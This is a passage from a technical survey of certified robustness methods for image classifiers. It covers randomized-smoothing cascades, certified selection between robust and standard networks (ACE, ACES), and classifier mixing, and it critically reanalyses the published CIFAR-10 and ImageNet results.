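The correction itself reduces the certified radius only slightly. Suppose the example with matching levels has ten classes and 10,000 votes per level, split exactly in proportion to the stated probabilities. With α = 0.001, the upper bound on the rival at σ = 1.0 is about 0.319, and the certified radius falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Almost all of that loss comes from sampling error and from bounding ten classes together.

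With only 100 votes per level, the rival's 30 votes give an upper bound just above 0.5. The formula then yields no positive radius, so the cascade can't certify the answer even though the σ = 0.5 level is confident. The upper bounds are also a safeguard when a higher level abstains only because it has too few votes, since they stop the cascade from certifying an answer that more votes at that level might contradict.

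### Where the cascade gains and loses

The table gives Jeong and Shin's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for single noise levels and for two cascades. All rows use the original denoiser.

| Noise levels | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.517 |
| 0.50 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 | 0.703 |
| 1.00 | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 | 0.538 |
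| 0.25 and 0.50 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.720 |
| 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 | 0.752 |

Compared with σ = 1.0 alone, the three-level cascade more than doubles certified accuracy at r = 0 and still certifies large radii. With 10,000 votes, σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.6, so every certificate at r = 2.0 must come from the σ = 1.0 level. The cascade's two-point gain at r = 2.0 therefore can't come from cascading and presumably reflects some other difference between the runs.

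The three-level cascade does worse than σ = 0.5 alone at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. Because σ = 0.5 is one classifier, this comparison avoids an objection raised by Jeong and Shin. They object to comparing a cascade with the best single level at each radius, because no one classifier achieves all of those figures. The cascade does worse because it accepts the first confident answer, even when a lower noise level would certify a larger radius. For example, if an image has a confidence of 0.55 at σ = 1.0 and 0.95 at σ = 0.5, the cascade stops at σ = 1.0 and certifies a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.5 alone would have certified 0.82.

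Jeong and Shin also describe a rule that avoids this by computing the vote at every level and using the level with the largest radius. Its certificate is half the gap between the winner's best value of σΦ⁻¹(probability) and the best value of any rival at any level. In the example with matching levels, this gives (0.74 + 0.52)/2, or 0.63, compared with the cascade's 0.52. But the rule always takes the full number of votes at every level, which triples the computation for three levels, and it needs precise estimates to avoid abstaining. Jeong and Shin prefer the cascade for that reason.

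### Training the levels to abstain on their errors

A confident error is worse in a cascade than in a single smoothed classifier, because it keeps the input from reaching the lower noise levels as well as the fallback. Each level also adds its own confident errors. On CIFAR-10, using three noise levels instead of σ = 1.0 alone cut errors made without a confident majority from 43.8% to 5.0% of images, but raised confident errors from 7.6% to 14.5%.

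The denoiser fine-tuning that Jeong and Shin use against these errors leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two penalties to the denoiser's usual training loss:

- The Brier loss is the squared distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities for a denoised image and the ideal prediction, which puts probability 1 on the true class. It applies when the classifier is right or unsure, and it skips confident mistakes.
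- The anti-consistency loss is the penalty mentioned earlier for two noisy copies that receive the same wrong label. It equals the sum of the squared class probabilities for one of the copies. With ten classes, that sum is 1 when all the probability is on one class and 0.1 when it is spread evenly, so the penalty pushes the prediction towards indecision.

The loss formula also has a term meant to keep the other copy's prediction fixed. As written, this term is always zero and has no gradient, so only the penalty on the single copy has any effect. Two noisy copies substitute for the thousands of votes needed to tell whether an error is confident, and they require less computation.

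The next table shows how these losses affect a three-level cascade on CIFAR-10. All figures except the ACR are certified accuracy in percent.

| Added training loss | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 0.579 |
| Cross-entropy | 77.9 | 39.6 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 0.605 |
| Brier | 77.6 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 16.3 | 0.666 |
| Brier and anti-consistency | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 0.645 |
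| Brier and double-weight anti-consistency | 80.1 | 39.2 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 0.625 |
| Anti-consistency only | 83.9 | 37.8 | 19.8 | 11.5 | 0.566 |

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps rewarding a network for raising a probability from 0.99 towards 1. The Brier loss rewards this much less, and Jeong and Shin suggest that such extreme confidence is unnecessary for heavily noised images. The Brier loss gives larger radii than the anti-consistency loss, which gives more correct answers at r = 0.

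For a system with a fallback, the split between confident errors and errors made without a confident majority matters more than the ACR. The anti-consistency loss alone reduces confident errors from 14.5% to 11.4%. Using both losses, the default, raises them to 16.8% but reduces the other errors from 5.0% to 3.6%. The fallback cannot correct confident errors, so with the same votes and threshold, accuracy with fallback could reach at most 88.6% with the anti-consistency loss alone, 85.5% with no added loss and 83.2% with both. Jeong and Shin say that their fine-tuning reduces both kinds of error, but their figures show this only for the anti-consistency loss alone.

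They chose to fine-tune the denoiser because one denoiser serves every noise level, whereas fine-tuning the classifier would ideally produce a separate network for each level. In a test at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning either one alone gave an ACR of 0.664, compared with 0.639 for fine-tuning neither and 0.673 for fine-tuning both. Fine-tuning the denoiser took about a day and a half on one GPU for CIFAR-10, and four days on eight GPUs for ImageNet.

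### Why separately trained networks cascade badly

Jeong and Shin also built cascades from networks trained separately at each noise level, with no denoiser. One set used ordinary noise training, and the other used consistency training, which penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image.

At σ = 0.25 alone, certified accuracy at r = 0 was 87.0% with noise training and 84.9% with consistency training, not far below the 89.5% of denoised smoothing. In a three-level cascade, accuracy fell to 70.7% with noise training and 57.6% with consistency training, compared with 80.5% for denoised smoothing. The σ = 1.0 networks alone had similar accuracies of 42.2% and 43.1%, so adding the lower noise levels gained 28.5 percentage points with noise training but only 14.5 with consistency training.

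Jeong and Shin attribute the drop to disagreement between levels. Networks trained separately can predict different classes for the same image, and the cascade returns the wrong one if the σ = 1.0 network is confident in it. A shared denoiser and classifier make predictions at different levels more likely to agree, even when their confidence differs. Consistency training probably makes the drop larger, even when it improves the network at a given noise level, because it rewards steady predictions and so the σ = 1.0 network abstains less often on images it gets wrong.

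### Training against the denoiser's errors

The denoiser's errors also affect how often each level abstains. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* adapts the classifier to those errors. After one-step denoising, the image equals

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where x is the clean image, ε is the noise that the method added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images moved further from the originals as σ rose, both in Euclidean distance and on a measure of perceived similarity.

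The paper calls this difference "covariate shift" because the classifier learned from clean images and now receives imperfectly denoised ones. The denoiser causes this shift even when the test images come from the same source as the training images. Fixing it may not help with distribution shift in the test data, or vice versa.

The method starts with random noise and adjusts it in small steps to maximize the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then trains the classifier to label that image correctly. The paper reports higher certified accuracy and ACR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The training objective rewards correct labels but, unlike the anti-consistency loss, has no term that divides the votes when the classifier is wrong. Higher certified accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the classifier abstains on more of its errors.

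### Choosing one noise level per input

A cascade finds a suitable noise level by trial, but another approach is to predict the level for each input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this is appealing because inputs near a boundary between classes may need light noise to keep their correct label, while inputs far from one can take heavy noise and gain a larger radius. Jeong and Shin measured the noise level at which most noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image were no longer assigned to the true class, and found that it varied widely. Images of ships tolerated more noise than those of most other classes, possibly because of the sea around the ships.

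The standard certificate assumes the same σ at x and at every nearby point. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who moves the input also changes the noise, which breaks this assumption. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that earlier methods did not account for this, so their certificates were not justified. It also proves that for the usual style of proof to work in high dimensions, σ can change by only a small percentage per unit of distance.

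Even a 4% change in σ can ruin the guarantee, because a worst-case base classifier could tell the two noise levels apart from the length of the noise alone and vote differently at each. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 from one draw to the next, while the typical length at σ = 0.52 is 28.8. The paper offers a valid method with a slowly varying σ, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* judges that it brought no notable gain in certified accuracy. Other methods assign a fixed σ to a region around each test input and store it, which makes later predictions depend on earlier inputs.

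Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, get around the restriction by certifying the choice of σ itself. They prove that σ may vary freely across the input space as long as it stays constant within the certified region. Their system has two parts:

1. A smoothed classifier whose "classes" are the available noise levels selects σ for the input. Its own noise level is fixed at 1.0, and CERTIFY gives a radius R_σ within which the selection stays the same.
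2. A second smoothed classifier labels the input with the selected σ and certifies the label within a radius R_c.

The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. For example, if the selector picks σ = 0.5 with confidence 0.8, R_σ is 0.84. If the label has confidence 0.93, R_c is 0.74, so the final radius is 0.74. If the selector's confidence were only 0.6, R_σ and the final radius would both be 0.25. Each part uses half of the permitted error rate, which reduces the radius only slightly. In one of the paper's examples with 100,000 votes, it falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

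To train the selector, Sun and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to estimate each training image's radius at every noise level. They then give each level a target probability proportional to the exponential of its radius. If the radii at three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the targets are about 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal, which reflects how little a poor choice would matter. Preparing this training data for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

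After fine-tuning their classifier, they compared the system with a cascade that used the fine-tuned denoiser. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The last row for each dataset shows a single noise level without fine-tuning.

| Dataset and method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, selected σ | 70.5 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 only | 73.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
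| ImageNet, cascade | 75.0 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, selected σ | 74.0 | 60.6 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 only | 74.4 | 64.4 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over the cascade of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first is a rise of about six percentage points. On ImageNet, the gains at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are between 2.8 and 7.0 percentage points. The cascade still does better at radius 0 on both datasets, and at radius 2.0 on ImageNet.

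On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 alone did better than the selected levels at every reported radius up to 1.5. The selector's advantage is that it can also certify radii too large for σ = 0.5. Giving it more levels doesn't always help. In a CIFAR-10 test without classifier fine-tuning, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 48.4% with a choice of σ = 0.25 and 0.5, 41.3% with 1.0 added, and 35.0% with 0.75 added as well.

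The selector and the cascade take similar amounts of time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took an average of 22.6 seconds with the selector, 20.2 with the cascade and 14.1 with one noise level. The cascade needed 42.2 seconds when it had to try all three levels, while the selector's time was the same for every image.

In a system with a fallback, the cascade has another advantage because an image that fails at one noise level can still succeed at a lower one. The selector chooses only one noise level, and if the vote at that level is divided, the image goes straight to the standard classifier. Certified accuracy counts any image sent to the standard classifier as an error in either system, so the comparison above cannot show which would be more accurate with a fallback.

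The selector is better suited to separately trained networks because it certifies which network will answer, so confident errors by other networks cannot interfere. Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one network specialized for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger specialists improved the balance between accuracy and radius, and the two networks did not need to agree.

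## Certifying the choice between the two networks

When a system falls back after an abstention, one vote determines both the label and whether the standard classifier is needed. An alternative design separates these decisions by using a selector to choose which of two networks should answer. An attacker could try to change that choice, so the selector also needs a certificate.

### ACE: a certified switch

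Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced this design under the name ACE. In symbols,

F(x) = s(x)·F_certify(x) + (1 − s(x))·F_core(x).

F_certify is a network with provable robustness, F_core is the standard classifier, and s(x) is the selector's output. Since s(x) is always 1 or 0, the formula selects the output of one network instead of averaging the two. A robust answer requires certificates for both F_certify and s, because if a small change to the input could flip the selector, the answer would then come from the unprotected standard classifier.

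ACE has two kinds of selector. One is a separate network that learns to predict which inputs the certified network can handle. The other uses the entropy of the certified network's output, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. If the entropy is below a threshold, the certified network answers.

ACE uses deterministic certification, not random noise, which computes a set containing every output a network could produce under the allowed changes to an input. On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on unattacked images and 27.5% certified accuracy when every pixel value may change by up to 2/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so the result is not directly comparable with the certified accuracies at fixed ℓ2 radii given earlier.

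The standard classifier can be any existing network, but the other parts need special training. The instructions for the released code, eth-sri's *ACE*, recommend initializing a learned selector with the certified network's weights. If entropy is the selector, they recommend retraining the certified network with an added entropy term. They also recommend switching off certification of the standard classifier, because it is usually infeasible. Deterministic certification scales poorly to large networks, which limited ACE on harder tasks.

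### ACES: smoothing the selector

*Robust and Accurate* replaces the deterministic certificates with randomized smoothing, in a method called ACES. The main ACES selector again uses entropy. Each noisy copy of the input passes through the certified network's base classifier. If the entropy of the output is at most a threshold θ, that copy counts as a vote for the certified network, and otherwise for the standard classifier.

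The entropy scale runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when the probability is spread evenly over all classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an even split between two classes has an entropy of about 0.10, and an even split among eight has about 0.30. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an even split between two has an entropy of about 0.30, so the same threshold corresponds to a different number of evenly split classes on each dataset.

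The certification procedure has six steps:

1. As in CERTIFY, use 100 noisy copies to guess the selector's usual choice and the certified network's usual class.
2. Use 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of each.
3. If the choice is the certified network and both bounds exceed one half, return the class with radius σΦ⁻¹(the smaller bound).
4. If the choice is the standard classifier and its bound is at least one half, return the standard prediction with radius zero.
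5. If neither case applies, check whether the certified network's class has a bound of at least one half and matches the standard prediction. If so, return that class with radius zero.
6. Otherwise, abstain.

Using the smaller bound in step 3 is the same as taking the smaller of two radii, one for the selection and one for the class, as in the noise-level selector described earlier. Beyond the selection's radius, the standard classifier might answer, and its label there is not guaranteed.

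Either bound could be wrong, so the Bonferroni correction described earlier gives each test half the total error rate, or 0.0005 when α = 0.001. The correction does not require the two errors to be independent, as Sun and colleagues note for their own two-part certificate. An entropy selector can therefore use the same noisy copies as the classifier, and one pass through the network supplies both votes.

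The stricter tests reduce the certified radii only slightly. With 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius falls from 1.91 to 1.89. *Robust and Accurate* reports that a smoothed ImageNet classifier alone has an ACR of 0.806 at σ = 0.5 and 1.023 at σ = 1.0. When ACES is set to use the same classifier for every input, the ACR falls to 0.800 and 0.997. The paper attributes both drops to the stricter tests. However, at σ = 1.0 these tests lower no single radius by more than about 0.024, so they cannot account for the whole fall of 0.026 in the average. The two runs probably differed in some other way too.

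### The ImageNet results

The main experiment used a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and consistency training as the certified network, and the larger EfficientNet-B7 as the standard classifier. The table shows the results at increasing entropy thresholds. "Natural accuracy" is the whole system's accuracy on unattacked images, and "share selected" is the share of images for which the selector chose the certified network with enough confidence. All figures except the threshold and the ACR are percentages.

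| Threshold θ | Share selected | Natural accuracy | Certified, r = 0.5 | Certified, r = 1.0 | Certified, r = 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 0.530 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 0.682 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 | 0.744 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 0.800 |

The standard classifier labels every image at θ = 0, and the certified network labels every image at θ = 1.0. Most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the easiest images. Sending the easiest 45% to the certified network lowers natural accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 28.2 points. Sending the next 33% lowers natural accuracy by another 11.2 points and raises certified accuracy by 11.0. Sending the last 22% lowers natural accuracy by 11.6 points and raises certified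 accuracy by only 3.0.

The accuracy formula for fallback systems applies here too, because the system's accuracy can differ from the standard classifier's only through images that the standard classifier does not answer. Dividing each loss in accuracy by the share of those images shows that the certified network was right less often than the standard classifier by roughly 8, 34 and 53 percentage points on these three groups. The figures are approximate because the selector is undecided on a few images. Across all the noise levels and training methods in the paper, no threshold gives higher natural accuracy than the standard classifier alone.

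At low thresholds, the selector also limits the certified radius. At θ = 0.1, it chose the certified network for 45.0% of images, but that choice was certified at radius 1.0 for only 31.8%. The certified network alone was correct and certified at radius 1.0 on 42.2% of images, so the system could not use some of that network's certificates.

In the paper's full tables, "certified accuracy at radius 0" includes correct standard predictions, which have no protection. At θ = 0 the figure is therefore 83.4%, even though the system certifies nothing. This measure is closer to accuracy with fallback than to the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier.

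### What 500 test images can show

The paper's results use every 100th image of the ImageNet test set, 500 in all, so one image changes the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80.0%, this is 1.8 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±3.5 points. The margin is ±3.9 points for the 28.2% certified accuracy and ±4.3 points for 42.2%.

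Comparisons between thresholds are more precise than these margins suggest, because every threshold was applied to the same images. The fall from 83.4% to 80.0% is a net loss of 17 images. The margin on that 3.4-point loss would be about 1.6 points if the certified network corrected none of the standard classifier's errors, and wider if it corrected some, because each correction would imply one more new error. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The rise in certified accuracy from 0 to 28.2% is far too large to be sampling error.

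Small differences between training methods are less reliable. At σ = 0.5, a certified network trained with plain noise had 78.6% natural accuracy and 28.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, with threshold θ = 0.2. Consistency training gave indistinguishable results at θ = 0.1, with 80.0% and 28.2%. Training on attacked noisy images gave 81.0% and 24.4% at θ = 0.2. Comparing the three at the same threshold would have been misleading, since the training method affects the entropy of a network's outputs.

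### Equal average radius, different certificates

*Robust and Accurate* reports that an ACES system whose certified network uses σ = 1.0 has natural accuracy 15.8 percentage points higher than a smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5, with the same ACR. The first two rows of the table show these two systems. The third row, taken from the previous table, shows an ACES system at σ = 0.5.

| System | Natural accuracy | ACR | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
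|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifier, σ = 0.5 | 57.0 | 0.806 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.4 | 72.8 | 0.800 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 20.2 |
| ACES, σ = 0.5, θ = 0.2 | 75.4 | 0.682 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 0 |

Natural accuracy improves and ACR stays the same, but certified accuracy drops sharply at ordinary radii, from 42.2% to 28.2% at radius 1.0. A smaller number of very large radii, including some above 3, keep the σ = 1.0 system's average up. Anyone who needs protection only up to radius 1.5 would do better with the third system, which has a lower ACR but higher natural accuracy and more certified answers at all three smaller radii.

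### Entropy or a learned selector

*Robust and Accurate* also tested a learned selector on CIFAR-10. Its training labels came from running the certified network on 1,000 noisy copies of each training image. An image got the label "certify" if the share of correct predictions reached a cutoff, either 0.5 or 0.95. The selector, which had the same architecture as the certified network, learned to predict these labels.

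The entropy selector worked better than the learned selectors. With plain noise training at σ = 0.25, it gave 94.6% natural accuracy and 29.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At a natural accuracy of about 95%, the learned selectors' certified accuracy was only 14.2% with the 0.5 cutoff and 17.0% with the 0.95 cutoff. For ACE, in contrast, a separate selection network had done much better than entropy.

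The paper does not explain the reversal. One possible cause is that the certified network was trained on the images used to make the labels, so it looked more reliable on them than it would on new images. The results for the selector with the 0.5 cutoff fit this explanation, since at a threshold of just 0.3 they were already identical to those from sending every image to the certified network.

Entropy also makes the trade-off easy to adjust. Once the system has stored the entropy of each noisy copy, a designer can try a new threshold by recounting the votes, without running either network again. On one graphics card, certifying and predicting 500 images at more than 100 thresholds took 23.8 hours for ImageNet (about 171 seconds per image) and 10.8 hours for CIFAR-10 (about 78 seconds per image).

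The other CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern as the ImageNet results. The standard classifier, LaNet, got 99.0% of the 500 test images right. When the certified network was a ResNet-110 with consistency training and σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 gave 94.4% natural accuracy and 22.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Using the certified network for every image gave 65.8% natural accuracy and 33.6% certified accuracy.

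*Robust and Accurate*, a 2022 ICLR workshop paper, reports results only on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It includes no corrupted or otherwise shifted test sets, so it does not show whether low entropy still identifies the images the certified network can handle when the test images differ from the training images.

### Certified selection compared with fallback on abstention

The table compares ACES with a system that has one noise level and returns the standard prediction after an abstention.

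| | Fallback on abstention | ACES with an entropy selector |
|---|---|---|
| The standard classifier answers when | no class has a confident majority | most noisy copies give high-entropy outputs |
| The certificate covers | the label | the label and the selection |
| Error rate per test | α | α/2 |
| The system still abstains when | never | the selector is undecided and step 5 finds no agreed class, or the selector chooses the certified network but its vote is split |
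| Network passes per noisy copy | one | one, or two with a separate selection network |

A fallback system uses the vote to choose between the two networks, so the choice needs no separate certificate. In ACES, the selector and the vote can give different results because the selector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is on each noisy copy, while the vote measures how much the predictions differ between copies.

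Suppose that on a ten-class problem every noisy copy gets probability 0.4 for "dog", with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The vote is unanimous, so a fallback system returns "dog" with the largest possible radius. The entropy is about 0.86, so ACES with θ = 0.5 uses the standard classifier instead. ACES can therefore correct some errors that a fallback system would certify.

Now suppose that half the copies put 0.99 on "dog" and half put 0.99 on "cat". The vote is tied, so a fallback system returns the standard prediction. The entropy of the prediction on each copy is only about 0.03, so the ACES selector chooses the certified network with high confidence. That network has no majority, so the system abstains. ACES could also return the standard prediction here without weakening the guarantee on certified answers, because both the selection and the class keep their majorities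 inside the certified radius.

The published CIFAR-10 figures favor ACES at radius 1.0, although no experiment compares the two designs with the same networks. With σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, ACES had 97.4% natural accuracy and 12.2% certified accuracy (with a sampling margin of about 2.9 points). Jeong and Shin's cascade, at a threshold of 0.95, had the 97.8% natural and 2.2% certified accuracy given earlier. At θ = 0.4, ACES had 94.4% natural and 22.6% certified accuracy, compared with 84.8% and 21.7% for the cascade at its default threshold. The systems differ in their networks, noise levels and numbers of votes, so the design may account for only part of the gap.

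That gap probably arises partly because a stricter threshold affects the radii differently in the two designs. In a fallback system, a higher abstention threshold shrinks the radius of every answer that passes it. At σ = 1.0, a threshold of 0.95 subtracts 1.64 from each radius. In ACES, a stricter entropy threshold sends more images to the standard classifier, but an image can keep a radius close to the maximum if nearly all its noisy copies stay below the threshold.

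The designs can also be combined. Sun and colleagues class ACE as "certified routing" and describe their own system as a more flexible router among specialized networks. Their system certifies the choice of noise level. All of its networks are smoothed, so it attempts certification whichever one it selects, whereas ACES attempts certification only when its selector chooses the certified network. Sun and colleagues set the selector's noise at least as high as any classifier's so that the selector does not lower the maximum certified radius. ACES meets this condition automatically because its selector and certified network use the same σ.

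### Mixing the outputs instead of choosing

A system can also avoid switching altogether by averaging the two networks' predicted probabilities. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, give class i the score

(1 − w)·g_i(x) + w·h_i(x),

where g_i is the standard classifier's probability, h_i is the robust classifier's probability, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The system returns the class with the highest score and never abstains.

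The certificate makes no assumption about how the standard classifier behaves under attack. In the worst case, the standard classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class, which gives that class a lead of 1 − w. The robust classifier can overcome this if its own lead over every other class is at least (1 − w)/w. The required lead is 0.25 at w = 0.8 and rises to 1, or complete certainty, at w = 0.5. Below w = 0.5, no lead is enough.

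Suppose w = 0.8, the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3, and the standard classifier gives "dog" 1.0. The scores are 0.40 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog", so "dog", the standard classifier's choice, wins. If the robust classifier had given "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, a lead of 0.3, "cat" would have won whatever the standard classifier predicted.

Bai and colleagues prove that if the robust classifier keeps the required lead throughout a given radius, the mixed system returns the robust classifier's label throughout that radius. One of their theorems covers any robust classifier whose probabilities change at a limited rate. For a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and w = 0.8, that theorem gives a radius of 0.17. The tighter bound on smoothed probabilities given earlier increases the radius to about 0.48. The lead stays at or above the required 0.25 as long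 as the top class has a probability of at least 0.625, which holds up to a distance of 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.625)).

A fallback system with an abstention threshold of 0.625 would have exactly the same radius. In general, a weight of w corresponds to a threshold of 1/(2w). The two systems differ below the threshold, where the fallback system returns the standard prediction alone, while the mixed system still combines both classifiers.

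Bai and colleagues mix the two networks' probabilities because probabilities are bounded. The raw scores from which a network computes them can be arbitrarily large, so a standard classifier under attack could outweigh any lead the robust network gives its predicted class. When they combined a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in several ways, a plain average of probabilities gave the best balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under a ten-step attack. They tested only that attack in this experiment and did not measure certified accuracy.

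Earlier work on mixing identifies the robust classifier's confidence as the main reason mixing helps. Mixing works well when the robust classifier's top class leads the runner-up by a large margin on images it gets right and a small margin on images it gets wrong, because the standard classifier can then overrule it mostly where it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) develops the approach with a nonlinear mix that needs no further training and keeps the robust classifier's weight between one half and one.

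## Accuracy on ordinary test data and the settings that move it

The main measurements of accuracy with fallback come from experiments that Jeong and Shin published in 2023. For each dataset, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their standard classifier was a ViT-B/16 that had first learned to match pictures with captions, a method called CLIP, and that they then trained further on that dataset. These classifiers correctly label 98.1% of CIFAR-10 test images and 85.2% of ImageNet test images. Each also labels the denoised copies. The denoisers were existing diffusion models with 50 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 552 million for ImageNet.

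As noted earlier, they used 10,000 votes per image for certified accuracy (at an error rate of 0.001) and 100 for accuracy with fallback.

### The published figures

The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives percentage points. "Fine-tuned" means the denoiser had the extra training described earlier, with both added losses.

| Dataset and noise levels | Denoiser | Certified accuracy at r = 0 | Accuracy with fallback | Gap to standard classifier |
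|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | original | 89.5 | 92.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | fine-tuned | 90.3 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | original | 75.3 | 88.8 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | fine-tuned | 75.1 | 88.6 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | original | 48.6 | 87.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | fine-tuned | 52.6 | 83.3 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, cascade 0.25–0.50 | fine-tuned | 85.1 | 92.5 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10, cascade 0.25–1.00 | fine-tuned | 79.6 | 90.1 | 8.0 |
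| ImageNet, 0.25 | original | 78.8 | 80.9 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | original | 65.8 | 79.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | original | 30.6 | 77.2 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, cascade 0.25–0.50 | fine-tuned | 76.6 | 83.8 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, cascade 0.25–1.00 | original | 69.0 | 82.6 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, cascade 0.25–1.00 | fine-tuned | 72.5 | 83.2 | 2.0 |

The fallback raises accuracy most under heavy noise. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed ImageNet classifier alone is right on fewer than a third of the images, but the system with the fallback is right on more than three quarters.

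Every system in the table is less accurate than the standard classifier alone, so someone who wants only the highest accuracy on ordinary images should run that classifier without the vote. Jeong and Shin write that their models "consistently outperform" in accuracy with fallback, but they are comparing them with other smoothed classifiers.

A change that raises certified accuracy can lower accuracy with the fallback. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the denoiser raises certified accuracy by 4.0 points but lowers accuracy with the fallback by 4.0 points. The same happens in networks trained without a denoiser. At σ = 1.0, consistency training gives slightly higher certified accuracy at r = 0 than plain noise training and certifies more images at radius 1.0, but its accuracy with the fallback is only 65.8%, compared with 75.6%. This is likely because the network abstains less often on images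 it gets wrong, which was also the explanation given earlier for its poor results in a cascade.

### A conflict between single levels and cascades

For the fine-tuned denoiser on CIFAR-10, the table lists 83.3% accuracy at σ = 1.0 alone and 90.1% when two lower noise levels are added in a cascade. These two figures cannot both come from the same scoring procedure, so the difference between them does not show that cascading makes a system with a fallback more accurate.

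A three-level cascade starts with the vote at σ = 1.0. If the number of votes and the threshold are the same, it repeats every wrong answer that the σ = 1.0 classifier gives alone, apart from chance differences in the noise. The single-level system is wrong on 16.7% of images. The standard classifier is wrong on only 1.9% of the test set, so the smoothed classifier must be wrong on at least 14.8%. The cascade would repeat those errors, so its accuracy could not exceed 85.2%. The same calculation for the two-level cascade gives a maximum of 90.5%, which is below the published figure of 92.5%.

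Jeong and Shin may have scored the single levels with PREDICT and the cascades with the stricter majority test in CERTIFY. PREDICT can return a class without a majority, so it leaves fewer images to the standard classifier and makes more mistakes itself. Running the released code under both rules would test this guess.

The ImageNet figures do not contradict each other in the same way, because the standard classifier makes enough errors there (14.8%) for a cascade to correct some. But the original denoiser's gain from 77.2% to 82.6% could be real only if the smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.25 and 0.50 beat the standard classifier by a wide margin on images where the σ = 1.0 vote was inconclusive, which seems unlikely on clean photographs.

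### What a cascade does to overall accuracy

The breakdown of CIFAR-10 errors given earlier allows a cleaner comparison because it bounds accuracy with fallback. This accuracy is at most 100% minus the share of confident errors. The fallback can add errors on at most 1.9% of the test set, the standard classifier's error rate. With confident errors on 7.6% of images, for example, accuracy with fallback is between 90.5% and 92.4%.

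The next table gives this range, in percent, for each system in the breakdown. The last two columns show what Jeong and Shin report in their main results and in their separate tests of individual settings.

| System | Errors without a confident majority | Confident errors | Possible accuracy with fallback | Main results | Settings tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0, original denoiser | 43.8 | 7.6 | 90.5–92.4 | 87.3 | – |
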